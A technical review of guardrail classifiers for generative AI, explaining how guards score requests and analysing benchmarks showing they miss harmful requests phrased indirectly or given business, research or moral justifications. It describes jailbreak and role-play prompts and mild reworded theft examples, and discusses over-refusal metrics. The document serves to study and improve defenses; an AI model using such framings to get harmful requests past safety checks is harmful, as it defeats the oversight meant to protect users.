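# Guardrail Classifiers for Generative AI: Why They Miss Morally Framed and Indirect Requests That They Catch When Asked Outright

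## What a guardrail classifier does and what it is asked to recognise

A guardrail classifier, or guard, is a model that reads the text going into or coming out of a generative AI system and labels it safe or unsafe. The system it protects, often a large language model behind a chatbot, is called the target model. If a user asks for help with a burglary, the surrounding software can use the guard's label to block the request before any answer reaches the user. Guards catch most requests that state a harmful aim outright, but they miss many more of those that leave the aim unsaid or present the act as fair or necessary.

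### Where the guard sits

A guard can check the user's request before the target model receives it, check the model's answer before the user sees it, or do both. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes guards as filters wrapped around the model. They are modular, so a developer can update one quickly without changing the model.

Checking a request is a different task from checking an answer. In *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced Meta's first guard, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) pointed out that users generally ask for information and help while the AI provides it, and they wrote a separate instruction for each side of the conversation. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. The question is safe, but the answer counts as criminal planning.

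Newer checks cover a model's reasoning and its unfinished answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer, and that work can contain harmful detail even when the final answer is a refusal. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 18 guards on the reasoning as well as on the prompts and answers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard built by Alibaba's Qwen team. One version labels an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the target model is still writing, so an application can cut the answer off partway.

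Developers also train target models to refuse requests themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents guards as extra layers on top of that training. A guard is a separate model with its own training data, and its verdict does not depend on what the target model would have done.

Some of a guard's catches are therefore redundant. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, argues that flagging a request adds nothing if the target model would have refused it anyway. The guard matters only for answered requests, meaning harmful requests that the target model would comply with if the guard let them through. A leak occurs when the guard passes such a request and the model answers it. Karne sampled the target model eight times on each request and counted the request as answered if at least one response complied.

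### One classification from start to finish

Llama Guard is itself a language model, and it classifies by completing a piece of text. The surrounding software assembles that text from four parts. The first is an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the AI's. The second is the policy, a numbered list of harm categories with a description of what each one forbids and allows. The third is the conversation, and the fourth is the required output format. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, name the violated categories on a second line.

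From this input, the model computes the probability of each possible next token. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as a score between 0 and 1. In the tiger example, the software runs the model twice. The model outputs "safe" when instructed to assess the user, and "unsafe" followed by the code for criminal planning when instructed to assess the AI.

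Google's ShieldGemma works slightly differently. Its prompt states one principle, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it, yes or no. *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives the formula that turns the reply into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

LL is the logarithm of the probability the model gives a word, and raising the settings T and α moves the score towards one half. Google's tests used T = 1 and α = 0, which makes the score the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.6, the score is 0.33. For a single verdict across several harm types, the software takes the highest score.

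The guard then flags anything that scores above a threshold. An application that reads only the more probable of two labels is in effect using a threshold of one half. The threshold can also be chosen from data. Karne ran every guard on 10,000 ordinary requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and set each guard's threshold at the score that 1% of the requests exceeded.

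The developer decides what happens to a flagged request, which can be blocked or examined more closely. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, then passes that content to a slower reasoning model to judge.

### From Llama Guard to the guards of 2026

Before Llama Guard, a developer who wanted a filter could use an online content moderation service, such as the Perspective API. Inan and colleagues objected that these services did not distinguish users from AI agents, each enforced a fixed policy, outsiders could not retrain them, and they used small models. Meta instead fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of its Llama 2 language model, meaning that it trained the finished model further on a specialised task. The data set contained 13,997 labelled prompts and responses and covered six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns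 and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.

When training Llama Guard, the researchers randomly deleted categories from the policy in the prompt. If they deleted the category that an example violated, they changed the example's label to "safe". This encouraged the model to judge by the categories listed in the prompt. Llama Guard's policy is therefore only loosely fixed, and a developer can supply other categories, with or without examples. However, *Opir* (2026) considers it a drawback of the whole design that changing the list requires either reworking the prompt or fine-tuning again.

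Later guards kept the same basic design but changed the labels. Meta's *Llama Guard 2* has 11 categories, and Llama Guard 3 has 14, taken from the industry consortium MLCommons, according to *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on a Polish-language guard. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to judge separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Refusal needs its own label because knowing that a response is harmless doesn't tell you whether it is a refusal. For example, if someone asks how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), a correct answer and a pointless refusal are both harmless.

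*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) presents IBM's guard, which answers yes or no with a confidence score. It has one umbrella category for harm, narrower ones such as violence and unethical behaviour, and room for risks that the developer defines. Qwen3Guard, trained on 1.19 million examples, adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. To assign this label, the Qwen team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made some stricter than others, and marked cases as controversial when the models' verdicts conflicted. The guard treats those cases as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

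OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, belongs to a second design. It takes a policy written by the developer and the content to judge, and reasons in text before giving a verdict. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI explains that an older classifier is not given the policy and instead infers the rules from thousands of examples that people labelled under it. The newer model takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The reasoning also leaves little gradation in the score. Karne found that the model's scores bunched so tightly near 1 that numerical noise decided some verdicts at the chosen threshold, and took a majority vote over three runs to compensate.

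A third design uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of the text of the request. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a request. Karne trained two probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, using 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The simpler probe reads the activations at the last token of the request, and the other learns which tokens to give weight to. A related method, Latent Guard, needs no such training. It averages the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then scores a new request by how much closer it is to the harmful average than to the harmless one. The target model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation, but each probe works for only one target model. Karne notes that companies now run probes in production.

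By late 2026 all these designs are in use side by side. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of supervision systems, covers dedicated guards such as Llama Guard 4, moderation services from Microsoft, OpenAI and Lakera, and general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used as supervisors. *UniGuard* (2026) includes guards for agents, which check a whole record of tool calls and results instead of one message. *AdaGuard* (2026) combines a policy supplied at run time with optional reasoning in a model of only 4 billion parameters. Small models are common because a guard has to run on every message. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard with 1.7 billion parameters that the company Sangfor put into production on 30 March 2026. Sangfor's security staff made most of its roughly 200,000 training records to clients' requirements.

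### How researchers score a guard

Suppose a test set has 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, and the target model would answer 20 of the harmful ones.

| Requests | Total | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, target model would refuse | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| Harmful, target model would answer | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guard flags (60 of 100, or 60%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags (20 of 1,000, or 2%). If the application blocks those 20, each is an over-refusal. Many comparisons also report precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful (60 of 80, or 75%), and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.67 here). Precision depends heavily on how much of the traffic is harmful. With 100,000 harmless requests instead of 1,000, the same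 guard would flag 2,000 of them and its precision would drop to about 3%, but its recall and false-positive rate would not change.

Karne added the split between the first two rows. This imaginary guard flags 70% of the requests that the target model would have refused and 20% of those it would have answered. Its overall recall of 60% doesn't show this difference or the 16 leaks.

All these figures are measured at a single threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the guard scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A guard can rank requests well and still miss many harmful ones at a given threshold. For example, suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05.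 The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83, but a threshold of 0.6 catches only one of the two harmful requests.

The false-positive rate in turn depends on which harmless text the researchers chose. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, first set thresholds on harmless chat prompts and then recomputed them on 71 harmless robot instructions, where one false alarm amounts to a rate of 1.4%.

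Every metric depends on somebody's judgement of what is harmful. Rao and colleagues had three people label each item in their test set and settled the prompt labels by majority vote. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity) was 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful, compared with 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal. Recall calculated from such labels partly measures how often the classifier's output matches the majority label.

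### Four meanings of "moral framing"

This kind of disagreement is most likely when a request is worded in moral terms. "Subtle moral framing" can mean at least four things, which call for different verdicts. The examples below are deliberately mild.

| Kind of request | Example | Should a guard flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overt request, for comparison | "How do I steal the bicycle locked up outside my office?" | Yes |
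| Aim left implied | "How might someone without the key ride home on the bicycle outside my office?" | Yes, if the context makes the aim clear |
| Harmful act presented as justified | "The owner never rides that bicycle and I need it for work, so it's only fair that I take it. How do I?" | Yes |
| Sincere question about right and wrong | "Is it wrong to keep a bicycle that its owner abandoned years ago?" | No, under most policies |
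| Wrong, but outside the policy | "Write a text telling my friend that my bicycle is broken, so I don't have to lend it." | Only if the policy covers it |

Policies are fairly clear about implied aims. *ShieldGemma* extends its ban on harmful input to requests that contain nothing harmful themselves but seek harmful content from the model. It is difficult to tell when an indirect request is equivalent to a direct one. Karne used a workable test, which treats the two as the same if a full answer to either would satisfy the other. Someone who has lost the key to their own bicycle could ask the question in the table, so a guard that flagged it on the wording alone would sometimes block the owner.

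Moral framing and explicitness are separate properties of a request, though studies often mix them. Explicitness is how directly a request states its aim, and a moral framing adds a reason for that aim, so a request can be both explicit and morally framed. In an example from Padhi and colleagues' instructions to annotators, a user says that humanity needs saving and openly asks for help hacking into a computer. The instructions classify this as jailbreaking, the manipulation of an AI system into producing harmful content, and not as unethical behaviour. The annotators agreed less on jailbreaking than on any other prompt category.

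Under the usual policies, a good reason does not make prohibited content acceptable. Meta rules out content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" violent and non-violent crimes, so an answer that merely endorsed the bicycle thief's excuse would break the rule. Some reasons do change what the user is asking for, however. If a user says "It's my bicycle and I lost the key", the request is no longer about theft, but a guard cannot check whether the claim is true. Policies also make exceptions for certain contexts. *ShieldGemma* permits medical terms in its category for sexual content, and its definition of violent content makes an exception for historical or educational context. A guard that ignored every stated reason would misjudge these legitimate requests.

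A guardrail classifier should allow sincere moral questions, since they ask for a judgement and not for help with an act. The policy in Llama Guard's prompt makes this distinction by forbidding assistance and encouragement but allowing discussion. By contrast, the safety rules in *Libra* (2025), a paper on a guard for Chinese-language AI content, require staying out of moral debates and making no value judgements. Under those rules, the question about the abandoned bicycle may be acceptable, but any answer that takes a side is a violation.

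The last row of the table depends entirely on the policy. None of the 11 categories in Meta's Llama Guard 2 covers a small lie to a friend. Other policies are broader. Qwen3Guard has a category for "Unethical Acts" that includes legal behaviour considered unethical. Padhi and colleagues define unethical behaviour as violating "moral or legal standards", and Wu and colleagues include "Ethics and Morality" among the nine risk categories of their test set. A guard that applies Meta's policy and lets the bicycle excuse through is working as its developers intended, but the same verdict could count as a miss if it were scored against labels from one of the broader policies.

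## Comparisons of many guards on public and newly written prompts

A guard can score poorly only because a test applies a different policy from the one the guard learned. This problem affects every study that compares many guards on the same prompts. Researchers must choose the prompts, a label for each one, and a rule for turning verdicts into a score, and some of these choices move scores by tens of points.

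### How researchers build a guard benchmark

Most benchmarks reuse published prompts. Bassani and Sanchez (2024), in *GuardBench*, considered more than 100 data sets and kept 35, all public and in English. They excluded social network posts, because people write differently to a chatbot, and data sets labelled by an automated tool. They stripped the manipulative text from jailbreak prompts and kept only the underlying harmful requests. They then added translated prompts in four languages and 22,000 machine-written answers, for a total of 40 data sets.

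Other comparisons use many of the same sets. The counts below come from Bassani and Sanchez and from *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues.

| Test set | Contents | Prompts | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench Behaviors | Instructions written by a language model | 520 | 100% |
| HarmBench | Instructions written by people | 320 | 100% |
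| ToxicChat | Real messages to an online chatbot demo | 5,083 | 7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Mixed prompts, labelled in eight harm categories | 1,680 | 31% |
| WildGuardTest | Synthetic, real and annotator-written prompts | 1,725 | 44% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements that test for implied hatred | 940 | 43% |

Some prompt sets, such as ToxicChat, are labeled by people who read the messages and judged them. Others get their labels from how they were built. AdvBench's makers wanted harmful instructions, so every instruction in it counts as harmful. Of the 28 English prompt sets in GuardBench, 19 contain only harmful prompts, and a guard that flagged every message would score 100% on all 19. Bassani and Sanchez warn that such sets can reveal a guard's weaknesses but cannot establish its strengths.

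Nearly all comparisons reduce the labels to safe or unsafe. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on another guard, explains that existing data sets and guards define their categories in incompatible ways, so comparing them category by category would be unreliable. With only two labels, readers see the verdict but not the reason for it. Wu and colleagues found that earlier test sets typically give no evidence for their labels, so when a guard disagrees with a label, nobody can tell from the data set which is wrong.

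Researchers also disagree on which datasets are good enough to use. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which compares 14 guards on 79,331 samples, draws on RealToxicityPrompts. Bassani and Sanchez rejected that dataset because an automated tool had produced its labels.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested each guard on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, a 450-prompt set that tests for over-refusal. The firm averaged the F1 scores from the three sets with equal weight. This keeps ToxicChat, the largest set, from dominating the result, but it also makes one XSTest prompt count roughly eleven times as much as one ToxicChat prompt.

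F1 scores from different sets also aren't directly comparable, because precision depends on the share of harmful prompts in the set. A guard that flags 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.92 on a set that is half harmful, but only 0.70 on one that is 7% harmful, like ToxicChat.

A guard's results also depend on the policy in its prompt. Bassani and Sanchez tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, once with its developer's moderation prompt and once with the policy of MD-Judge, a guard built on a Mistral model of the same size. The two policies overlapped in content but differed in wording and structure. With MD-Judge's policy, recall on 40 instructions about controversial topics rose from 30% to 87.5%, and F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.42 to 0.67. Mistral-7B-Instruct often beat MD-Judge itself when using this policy, although it had not been trained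 as a guard.

Artificial Analysis dealt with this by running each guard as its developer documents and publishing every prompt it used. For guards that expect the user to supply a policy, the firm wrote one. It gave ShieldGemma a single broad guideline that covered more than the four categories Google advertises for it. Liu and colleagues left ShieldGemma out of their study because it checks only one policy at a time and the public sets mix many. NVIDIA, which sells guards and had several in the comparison, was Artificial Analysis' partner in the project. The firm says that it did the analysis independently, and others can check the set-up from the published prompts. It favours no vendor in its conclusion, which is that some guards catch more harmful prompts and also block more harmless ones, so the right choice depends on which error is worse for a product.

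### Young's ten guards and 145 new prompts

All three prompt sets in that comparison date from 2023 or 2024, so the developers of newer guards could have seen them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available guards from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI on 1,445 prompts, including some that no developer could have trained on.

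The 1,300 public prompts consist of 700 jailbreak prompts from two online collections, 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and 500 harmless messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. (Young's list of sources adds up to 1,545 because it includes 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts that his totals leave out.) Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are labeled harmful and 10 harmless. Most of the harmful ones include a professional or personal reason for asking. Each guard received each prompt once, and a rule-based program converted its reply into "refuse" or "allow".

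Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Every guard for which Young gives both figures did worse on the new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Young also broke the errors down by type of prompt, pooling the guards:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Wrong verdicts | Passed as safe |
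|---|---|---|---|
| New: business reason | 28 | 96.8% | 87.3% |
| New: edge of the policy | 10 | 88.9% | 87.8% |
| New: emotional or social pressure | 10 | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| New: multi-step scenario | 10 | 84.4% | 81.1% |
| New: research reason | 47 | 76.6% | 73.8% |
| Public: jailbreaks, first collection | 401 | 56.9% | 45.9% |
| Public: jailbreaks, second collection | 299 | 54.8% | 45.0% |
| Public: JailbreakBench categories | 100 | 8.9–27.8% | 7.8–24.4% |

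At face value, the guards caught most direct requests and missed almost everything that came with a respectable reason. They did worst on the 28 business prompts. The percentages are consistent with nine guards, which would have given 252 verdicts on these prompts, 8 of them correct. Llama Guard 3 1B caught a quarter of the prompts, which accounts for 7 of the 8 correct verdicts.

The samples are small. If one guard misses eight prompts out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Pooling nine guards gives 90 verdicts, but they all concern the same ten prompts, so one oddly worded prompt can produce nine errors. Young puts the margin of error for all 145 new prompts at 8.2 points. Qwen3Guard's drop is large enough to be credible given that margin, but little can be concluded about Granite-Guardian's.

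### What the 57-point drop measures

Young's headline comparison is flawed because harmless prompts make up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one. A guard that passed every prompt as safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, so it would appear to lose 31 or 32 points on "novel attacks" without having changed its behaviour.

The last two columns below separate the two effects by using his totals to estimate recall on the harmful prompts alone. The estimates assume that each guard did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

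| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
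| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

After the correction, the three best-performing guards still show a real drop, and Qwen3Guard's is slightly larger than Young reported. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the drop shrinks from 26 points to about 3, because the guard was already missing nearly four in five of the public harmful prompts.

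Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and Llama Guard 3 1B had the smallest drops in score, and Young suggests that either may be the better choice where an organisation expects new kinds of attack. This advice is doubtful because both guards caught only about half of the harmful prompts and mishandled about a third of the harmless ones. Flagging prompts by coin toss would also catch half of the harmful prompts in both sets, with no drop.

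Part of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's poor score is also an artefact of how Young read its replies. He reports that it gave the right verdict on 49.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly allowed 12.5%. For the remaining prompts, almost 38%, the program could not read a verdict in the reply, and these replies count as errors. In 11.1% of cases it wrote an ordinary chatbot answer instead of a label, and NVIDIA's guard did so in 13.6%. Young calls this "helpful mode" and treats it as a new kind of jailbreak, but it may equally have happened because the guards received their input in an unfamiliar format. When he ran five guards with seven prompt templates, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% on the same prompts, while Qwen3Guard's barely changed.

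Unreadable replies cannot explain Qwen3Guard's collapse, but the labels on the new prompts might. Young's appendix gives examples of the new prompts marked harmful, and many of them read as ordinary questions. One asks which household chemicals a person should never mix. In another, a customer who missed a return deadline because of a death in the family asks for a refund. A third asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. No policy published by a major guard developer prohibits asking for a refund, though a shop might not want its chatbot to grant one. A guard that labels these prompts safe is correct, but Young's scoring counts that answer as a miss.

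Other prompts in the appendix are closer to real misuse, such as requests made on behalf of a security team for ways around a login check. The published examples do not show how many of the 135 belong to each kind. Young reports very high agreement on the labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.89), but annotators can agree while applying a stricter policy than any guard's. He acknowledges that writing the prompts himself may have tilted them towards styles he expected to succeed.

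Young's table of results by type gives no rates for the 20 new prompts he wrote that are openly harmful or openly tell the system to ignore its rules. Those rates would allow the most useful comparison, because if guards caught these prompts but missed the ones with reasons attached, novelty alone could not explain the misses. His totals imply that the guards judged the 40 new prompts missing from the table correctly about 90% of the time. However, a diagram in the same paper shows a best detection rate of 50% for any new category, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

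### Why Llama Guard 3 gets such different scores

In Young's study, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 21.8% of harmful prompts. This is hard to square with other results for the same model.

Liu and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a guard's confidence matches its accuracy. On HarmBench's openly harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3 had an expected calibration error of 8.8%. A guard choosing between two labels is always at least 50% confident in its choice, so Llama Guard 3 must have flagged at least 41% of the prompts to have an error that small. The actual share is probably much higher, since Liu and colleagues found that most of its predictions had confidence above 90%.

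Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, measured an accuracy of 70.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B on GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine existing sets. They did not trust the original labels, so they replaced them all. Three language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic labelled each sample independently, and the researchers accepted a label only if all three agreed on both the verdict and the harm categories. Human annotators labelled the other 12,327 samples (38%). Qwen3Guard-4B was the most accurate of the guards tested as their developers released them, at 77.0%, and Llama Guard 3 1B scored 45.1%.

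The most likely reason for Young's low figure is his choice of harmful prompts. Three quarters of them (700 of 935) are jailbreak prompts from online collections. Many such prompts assign the chatbot a role without restrictions, and they count as harmful because they try to remove its rules. Meta's categories cover kinds of harmful content and don't include disabling a chatbot's rules, but IBM trained Granite Guardian to recognise jailbreaking as a separate category. Young notes that role-play jailbreaks were prominent among the 291 prompts that defeated at least seven guards. Bassani and Sanchez removed such text before testing, so the same guard would face an easier and more relevant task on their benchmark.

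His set-up may also have contributed. He wrote system prompts for each model and left Llama Guard 3 8B out of the template experiment, so nobody knows how much the format hurt its performance.

Results for IBM's guards conflict in the same way. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the top four Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86% across GuardBench's 40 datasets. IBM is reporting on its own models, but an outside study also rates the 5-billion-parameter version well above the 55.5% accuracy that Young reports.

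That study is *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also known as GuardSet-X. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 specific rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that break a given rule, and a further prompt produced a safe counterpart to each one on the same topic. The benchmark has over 100,000 examples, half of them harmful, and each is labeled according to how it was made.

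Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards and found that performance varied widely by domain. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 69.8% of the harmful cybersecurity examples but 7.5% of those about code generation. One guard's results on a single benchmark therefore ranged from well below Young's 21.8% to about 70%. Granite Guardian 5B had an average F1 of 0.75, while ShieldGemma-2B caught none of the harmful examples in finance or law.

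Soft wording explains little about these misses, because the researchers asked for examples that explicitly violate a rule. Llama Guard 3 probably passed most of the coding examples because many of the rules concern things like insecure programming patterns and biased code, which it was not built to detect. A guard can miss a plainly worded violation when the subject falls outside its training, and any study that compares different prompts will mix those misses with the ones that framing causes.

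The finding that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 beats the 8-billion one needs careful interpretation. Both Young and Kang et al. report it and take it as a sign that size does not guarantee better moderation. In POLY-GUARD, the small model's average F1 was 0.485, compared with 0.423 for the larger one. But its recall stayed between 44% and 53% in every domain, and its F1 and recall together imply a precision of about 50%. Random guessing would give about the same figures on a test set that is half harmful. The larger model flags less but is right more often when it does, and it ranks above the smaller one on GuardZoo.

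### Did the guards see the test in advance?

Young favors overfitting to public benchmarks as the explanation for the drop, possibly through contamination, where test prompts end up in a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering the answers. He concedes that his data cannot prove overfitting, since unfamiliar topics or styles would produce a similar gap.

A more extreme case comes from *GuardNet* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that a model reads). An existing detector, protectai-v2, had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts. *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorisation, but the type of prompt may be a simpler explanation. Half of the 200 prompts are harmless, and the other half ask directly for harmful content, with no trick or hidden instruction.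 A tool trained to spot manipulation would not be expected to flag any of them, whether or not it had seen test prompts before.

Milder forms of the problem are well documented. Bassani and Sanchez marked every result where a guard had been trained on the training portion of the dataset used to test it. On ToxicChat, the two marked guards had an F1 of about 0.82, and the best of the others reached 0.68. This training is legitimate because it uses separate examples, but it still teaches a guard the annotators' habits and the typical style of that dataset's prompts.

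GuardZoo shows how much of a guard's score depends on this kind of familiarity. Before any extra training, the guards that Mo and colleagues tested had accuracies from 45% to 77%. After they fine-tuned eight of them on GuardZoo's own training data, all eight scored between 87% and 90%. Most of the original difference between guards had come from which labels and categories they had already been trained on. Mo and colleagues also tested four fine-tuned guards on two sources held back from training, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.37 for Qwen3Guard-8B and from 0.90 to 0.66 for Llama Guard 3 8B. Some of that fall occurred because the held-back sources contain a much smaller share of harmful prompts, which in itself lowers F1. But both guards were tested on the same prompts, and Qwen3Guard-8B's score fell far more.

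The prompts in that experiment came from ToxicChat, which collects what people typed into a chatbot, and nobody had reworded them. So we should expect a guard to do much worse on unfamiliar prompts even if they contain no special framing, and an unknown part of Young's 57-point drop is this ordinary loss.

Familiar test sets may also make guards across the field look better than they are. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo et al., 2024) compared 18 defences against jailbreaks and found that simple baselines often did about as well as leading systems on unfamiliar data. The paper linked this result to the data sets available at the time. If a simple method scores about as well as a leading system on a benchmark, a high score there is weak evidence that a guard understands the purpose of a request.

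### Labels that change with the context

Labels would be a problem even in a perfectly clean test set, because whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking and where, and most test sets record neither.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *CASE-Bench*, measured how much context affects people's judgements of whether a request is safe to answer. They wrote two contexts for each of 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of prompts that models are supposed to refuse. One context was meant to make the request safe to answer and the other to make it unsafe. The contexts follow contextual integrity, a theory that whether a flow of information is proper depends on who sends it, who receives it and under what rules. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations of request and context, far more than the three or so annotators that most test sets rely on. The context had a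 large and statistically significant effect on their judgements (p < 0.0001).

This limits how accurate any guard can be without the context. Suppose people judge a request acceptable from a pharmacist on a hospital system but unacceptable from an anonymous user. A guard that reads only the request must give the same verdict both times, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. A test set with one label per request hides this error because the label reflects only one of the two contexts, which is usually left unstated.

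Even when language models are given the context, they sometimes disagree with people. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* results page lists how often seven models matched the human majority when given the context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people on 89% of the items. GPT-4o agreed on 78%, slightly less than a model whose developers had removed its safety training (80%). Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in the safe contexts, especially for commercial models. These were general-purpose models from 2024 acting as judges, so the percentages do not apply to today's guards.

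The result matters for Young's prompts because most of them supply a context. In one, a locksmith's apprentice asks how lockpicking works. Many people would accept that reason for asking, but Young labelled the prompt harmful. A panel like the one in CASE-Bench might well have labelled this and other prompts in the set harmless, and each reversed label would turn a miss into a correct verdict, though one could defend Young's label here because a guard cannot verify the apprenticeship.

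### Why these surveys cannot isolate framing

The large comparisons all show that a guard with a strong average can still have very low recall on particular subjects or sources, and that rankings change from one test set to the next. That is reason enough for an organisation choosing a guard to test candidates on its own traffic and under its own policy. Young's study adds a credible warning that guards with excellent public scores let through most requests that come with a professional reason attached. The warning applies to any company that wants to block such requests, even if one disagrees with the study's labels.

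These comparisons cannot show that the stated reason made the guards miss a request. In Young's paper, a typical public prompt asks outright for malicious software, while in a typical new one a supposed supplier asks about a company's procedures. The new prompt is politer and gives a reason, but it also concerns a different subject, asks for less dangerous information, comes from a different author and was never online for a developer to train on. Any of these differences could account for a different verdict. GuardZoo and POLY-GUARD have the same problem, because a change of source or domain alters many things at once.

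Using 14,500 new prompts instead of 145 would narrow the confidence intervals but would not remove any of the differences between the two sets. These comparisons also test guards without a target model behind them, so they do not show which of the missed prompts would have become leaks.

To measure the effect of framing, a researcher has to hold the request constant and change only the wording. The test also needs harmless requests in the same softened style, because otherwise a guard that simply flags phrases such as "for my research" would appear to recognise harm.

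## Experiments that reword the same request

Karne ran the cleanest test of this kind so far, using 647 harmful requests. Each request has three versions that differ in explicitness, and Karne sent all three to the same guards and the same target model. For the bicycle theft described earlier, the user in the blunt version would say they want to steal the bicycle and get away with it. In the direct version, they would ask how to take it. In the indirect version, they would leave the aim unsaid, for example by asking how somebody without the key might ride it home.

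### How the three versions were made

The requests come from three public collections: 193 from Aegis 2.0, 168 from HarmBench and 286 from StrongREJECT. A language model, Claude Opus 5, rated each original on a three-level scale of explicitness and wrote versions for the other two levels, leaving the original unchanged. Only 14 of the 647 originals were indirect, so a guard can score very well on collections like these while missing most implied harm.

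Two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, checked whether each rewrite preserved the request and its level of detail, and scored its wording from 1 to 10. Karne accepted a set of three only if both models confirmed the intent and the average score rose by at least two points at each step. Of the 714 original requests, 67 dropped out. The rewriter refused 29 of these, mostly biological ones, and another 24 had direct and blunt versions that were only paraphrases of each other.

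Two people then checked 100 sets in shuffled order. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They matched the full intended order of explicitness in only 38% and 33% of the sets, compared with 17% expected from guessing, mostly because they found the direct version more explicit than the blunt one. Their ratings therefore give good support for ranking the indirect version as the least explicit, but only weak support for the order of the other two.

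Length doesn't explain the results below. Flag rates rise from the indirect versions to the direct ones and again to the blunt ones, but the median length drops from 46 tokens to 20 and then rises to 32.

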